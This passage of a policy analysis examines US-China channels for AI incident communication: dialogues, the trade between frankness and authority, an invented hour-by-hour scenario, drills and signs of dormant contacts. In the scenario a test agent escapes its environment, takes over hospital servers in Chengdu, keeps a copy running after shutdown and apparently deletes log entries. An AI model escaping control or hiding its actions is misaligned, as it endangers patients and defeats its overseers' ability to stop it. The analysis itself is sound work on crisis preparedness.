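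| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Leading computer scientists and some governance experts | A signed public declaration | Judging whether an explanation is technically plausible |
| Official talks | Serving officials | Agreements, some of them unwritten | Sending an authorised message |

NCUSCR has better access to governments than its unofficial status suggests. NCUSCR says that it and its Chinese partner send each joint text to the relevant agencies in both countries. It met senior Chinese officials after its separate security dialogue in October 2025. Its members could therefore vouch for a caller, but they have no access to a company's logs.

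The CSIS dialogue covers economics broadly, including AI. Scott Kennedy told NPR that such talks provide "a sort of road map" of how each side might act and react in different scenarios. An American official could use that knowledge when wording a warning, without anyone having to call Beijing.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the closest of the four to a scientists-only format. At their fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, participants warned that AI could help criminals and terrorists carry out cyberattacks that shut down hospitals. Their declaration, which appears in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), calls for countries to share signs of AI-enabled attacks. It deals mainly with people misusing models, though it ends by mentioning loss of control.

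Andrew Yao, a Chinese computer scientist and one of its signatories, is better placed than most scientists to be heard by officials in Beijing. He helped found the dialogues, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). He also helps lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a post by MIRI, an American research non-profit. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the association to a small group of scientists who were worried about AI and took part in international forums. A foreign scientist could telephone Yao, who would probably know whom to tell, but it is much less certain that a minister would act on what he said.

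Only officials can commit a government, but they also bring other issues between the countries into talks on AI safety. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that China and the United States discussed AI during economic and trade consultations in September 2026. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the US Treasury and State departments helped to draft new chip restrictions in November. Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department could run the American side of an incident channel, so an official who reports an accident to Beijing might come from a department that has just helped to restrict China's access to chips.

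Official talks also need preparation that unofficial ones can do without. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, calls the Biden administration's only round of AI talks "shambolic" because the two sides had not agreed an agenda. He has found progress in the Brookings dialogue uneven, with some meetings that seemed to achieve nothing and then sudden advances. Official talks may not be given the seven years that the Brookings dialogue has had to show results.

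### Frankness and authority

Experts are frank when they speak only for themselves, but they are useful in an emergency when a government stands behind what they say or will act on what they report. It is hard to combine that independence with that authority.

Suppose an American evaluator tells a Chinese colleague, "Our tests would probably miss an agent that deletes its own logs." If she speaks for herself, this is a helpful remark between professionals, but if she speaks for the government, it is an official admission of weakness, which her superiors will probably tell her not to make. But when an agent does escape, the Chinese colleague will want to know whether the US government stands behind her explanation, and an independent evaluator cannot say that it does.

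In NCUSCR's October 2025 text, participants wanted the dialogue on loss of control to be free of "bilateral pressures". They also wanted unofficial talks to have a formal link to official ones, but such a link gives each government a reason to control who attends.

One option is to choose someone who has both an independent reputation and an official post, as Yao does, but foreign colleagues may then be unsure which role that person is speaking in. Another is to have independent experts meet privately while officials run the channel, but the officials then have to know which experts to call in an emergency. The most promising arrangement is probably to let an evaluator speak freely in ordinary meetings and give them standing permission to pass on a short list of agreed facts during an incident, such as when an agent left its test and whether anyone has stopped it. The government would stand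 behind only those facts.

### The hospital case, hour by hour

The following timeline is invented, and all three runs open the same way. Relations between the two countries are tense, but neither government has cut off contact.

- **Hour 0.** It is 10 a.m. on a Saturday in Beijing and 10 p.m. on Friday in Washington. An agent that a Californian company is testing gets out of its test environment and takes over servers at a hospital group in Chengdu. Patient records go offline, and ambulances have to go elsewhere.
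- **Hour 2.** The hospital's engineers trace the commands to a rented server in the United States. They tell the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator.
- **Hour 3.** An alarm goes off at the company. The night engineer stops two copies of the agent but misses a third.
- **Hour 6.** The company finds the hospital's addresses in the agent's logs.
- **Hour 12.** Chinese leaders meet. They can wait, or they can disable the American data centre that the commands came from, which also serves American hospitals.

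#### No prior contact

The company's lawyers want to establish the facts before telling anyone. New York's RAISE Act gives the company about 72 hours to report, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, an article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP). That is six times as long as the Chinese leaders will take to meet.

At hour 8 an executive calls the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American AI safety institute. Nobody there knows whom to call in Beijing, so CAISI tells the State Department. At hour 11 the American embassy reaches the duty desk at China's foreign ministry and says, "A private company's AI system may have entered a network in your country. We are looking into it." The embassy attaches no evidence, and nobody at the desk could read a log. Washington could have sent the same message after a deliberate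 attack. At hour 12 China's leaders know little beyond their own regulator's finding that the commands came from America, and they order the data centre disabled.

Premises 1 and 2 were false before the incident began, because the two sides had no ties and no common terms. Premises 4 and 5 could not hold either, because they depend on people who have such ties.

#### Expert contact only

This time, a university evaluator in California has spent three years testing public models with a colleague in Shanghai. The company asks her for help at hour 7, and she recognises the hospital's addresses as Chinese. She has signed a confidentiality agreement, so she may not share the logs. She asks the State Department whether she may call Shanghai, but it is the middle of the night in Washington and she gets no answer.

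At hour 8 she calls her colleague anyway and says that an agent has escaped from a test, one copy may still be running, and she knows of no order to attack. He understands at once and asks whether the agent can alter logs. He cannot tell her what the hospital has found, and he needs his institute's approval to report a foreign call. His report reaches the regulator at hour 14, two hours too late.

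Premise 4 fails here on both sides. Her personal tie was strong enough for her to take a risk, and he believed her, but neither had permission to say what mattered. Even a prompt report might have misled Beijing, because officials could have mistaken her own initiative for a message from the American government. Scali's conversation with Feklisov misled Washington in a similar way in 1962.

#### Expert contact and an official channel

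Suppose now that American companies must tell CAISI within an hour if an agent leaves its test environment, and that both governments staff a channel around the clock. The evaluators from California and Shanghai are on call for it and have standing permission to exchange an agreed set of records.

At hour 4 the company calls CAISI. At hour 5, before anyone in America knows about the hospital, the State Department sends a first notice: "An AI agent left a test at 02:00 UTC. Two of three copies stopped at 05:00. We do not know which networks are affected. We have no evidence so far that anyone directed it." The Chinese regulator connects the notice with Chengdu within minutes.

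By hour 7 the two evaluators are on a call, and the Americans have sent a timestamped list of the agent's commands. The hospital recorded 43 commands, but the American list has only 40. The missing three look like concealment to a suspicious official. The Shanghai evaluator has seen agents delete log entries in joint tests, so he can explain to his own officials that the agent may have deleted these, though he can't rule out that a person did.

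The 40 matching commands prove where the intrusion came from but not whether it was intended, because a deliberate attacker could supply them too. The best available evidence about intention is that the agent tried 61 other addresses in the same way, 20 of them American. Chinese officials can ask some of the owners directly. An attacker could have included those targets as cover but would have had to plan it in advance. At hour 9 the company stops the last copy of the agent, and the hospital sees the commands stop.

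At hour 12 the leaders' own regulator tells them that an accident is more likely than an attack. They postpone their decision for a day and demand the complete logs.

| Premise | No prior contact | Experts only | Experts and official channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lasting ties | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| 2. Shared terms and methods | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| 3. Ties outlast a break | No ties to test | Untested | Untested |
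| 4. Reach and permission | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| 5. Belief and a changed decision | Fails | Not reached in time | Holds for a day |

Premise 5 holds in the last run only because the invented leaders were willing to wait. If they had already wanted a confrontation, the three missing commands would have given them an excuse. If either government had cut off contact over chips a month earlier, premise 3 would have failed and the call might have gone unanswered.

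The three runs also do not include an official channel staffed by strangers. Strangers could have sent the same notice, commands and list of addresses, and with the invented figures used earlier, the records alone made an accident likely enough to justify waiting. The evaluators' history of working together mattered mainly when somebody had to explain the missing commands. Routine joint work may therefore add less to a well-designed channel than its supporters expect, though it may help more when the evidence sent is incomplete.

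### Exercises

A rehearsal would reveal most of the failures in these runs. The simplest exercise is an unannounced call, which tests whether somebody answers and can find a specialist. A tabletop exercise, in which officials talk through an invented incident, tests whether they know who may approve a message. A fuller drill would include a company's lawyers and engineers and measure how long they take to release a log.

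A few successful test calls are weak evidence that future calls will reach someone who can read a log. If one call in five fails to reach such a person, three test calls would all succeed, and so miss the problem, about 51% of the time. Ten would all succeed only about 11% of the time. The organisers should also make some of the calls at weekends and during political quarrels, when a failure is most likely.

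Xiao Qian proposes joint or parallel drills, of which parallel drills are the more cautious option. In a parallel drill, each government works through the same invented incident at home, and the two then compare how long each step took. Neither has to show the other its internal procedures, but neither finds out whether the other's staff understand its messages. A joint drill would test that, but the governments would reveal more about their procedures. No drill can reproduce the fear that a real attack may be under way, so drills can test premises 2 and 4 much better than premise 5.

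### Signs that a contact exists in name only

Elmgren and Koh report that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after the 2001 collision near Hainan. China also left the telephone link between the defence ministries unused during Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, although neither government had formally suspended it. Elmgren and Koh recommend regular non-emergency use of an AI channel, which would show earlier whether one side had stopped answering.

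Other signs of weak contacts appear before a crisis. Participants may hear nothing from one another between annual meetings, or the joint text may repeat last year's recommendations. The contact list may include people who left their posts two years ago. Perhaps the most telling sign is that nobody knows who would answer the phone on a Sunday.

US-China trade contacts have started faster than the two countries' AI incident channel. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to create a Board of Trade. It held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and its working group on agriculture is due to meet for the first time soon, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The two governments agreed on the AI channel only in September, so its slower start may mean little. But as of late November, neither had said publicly which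 office would answer a test call.
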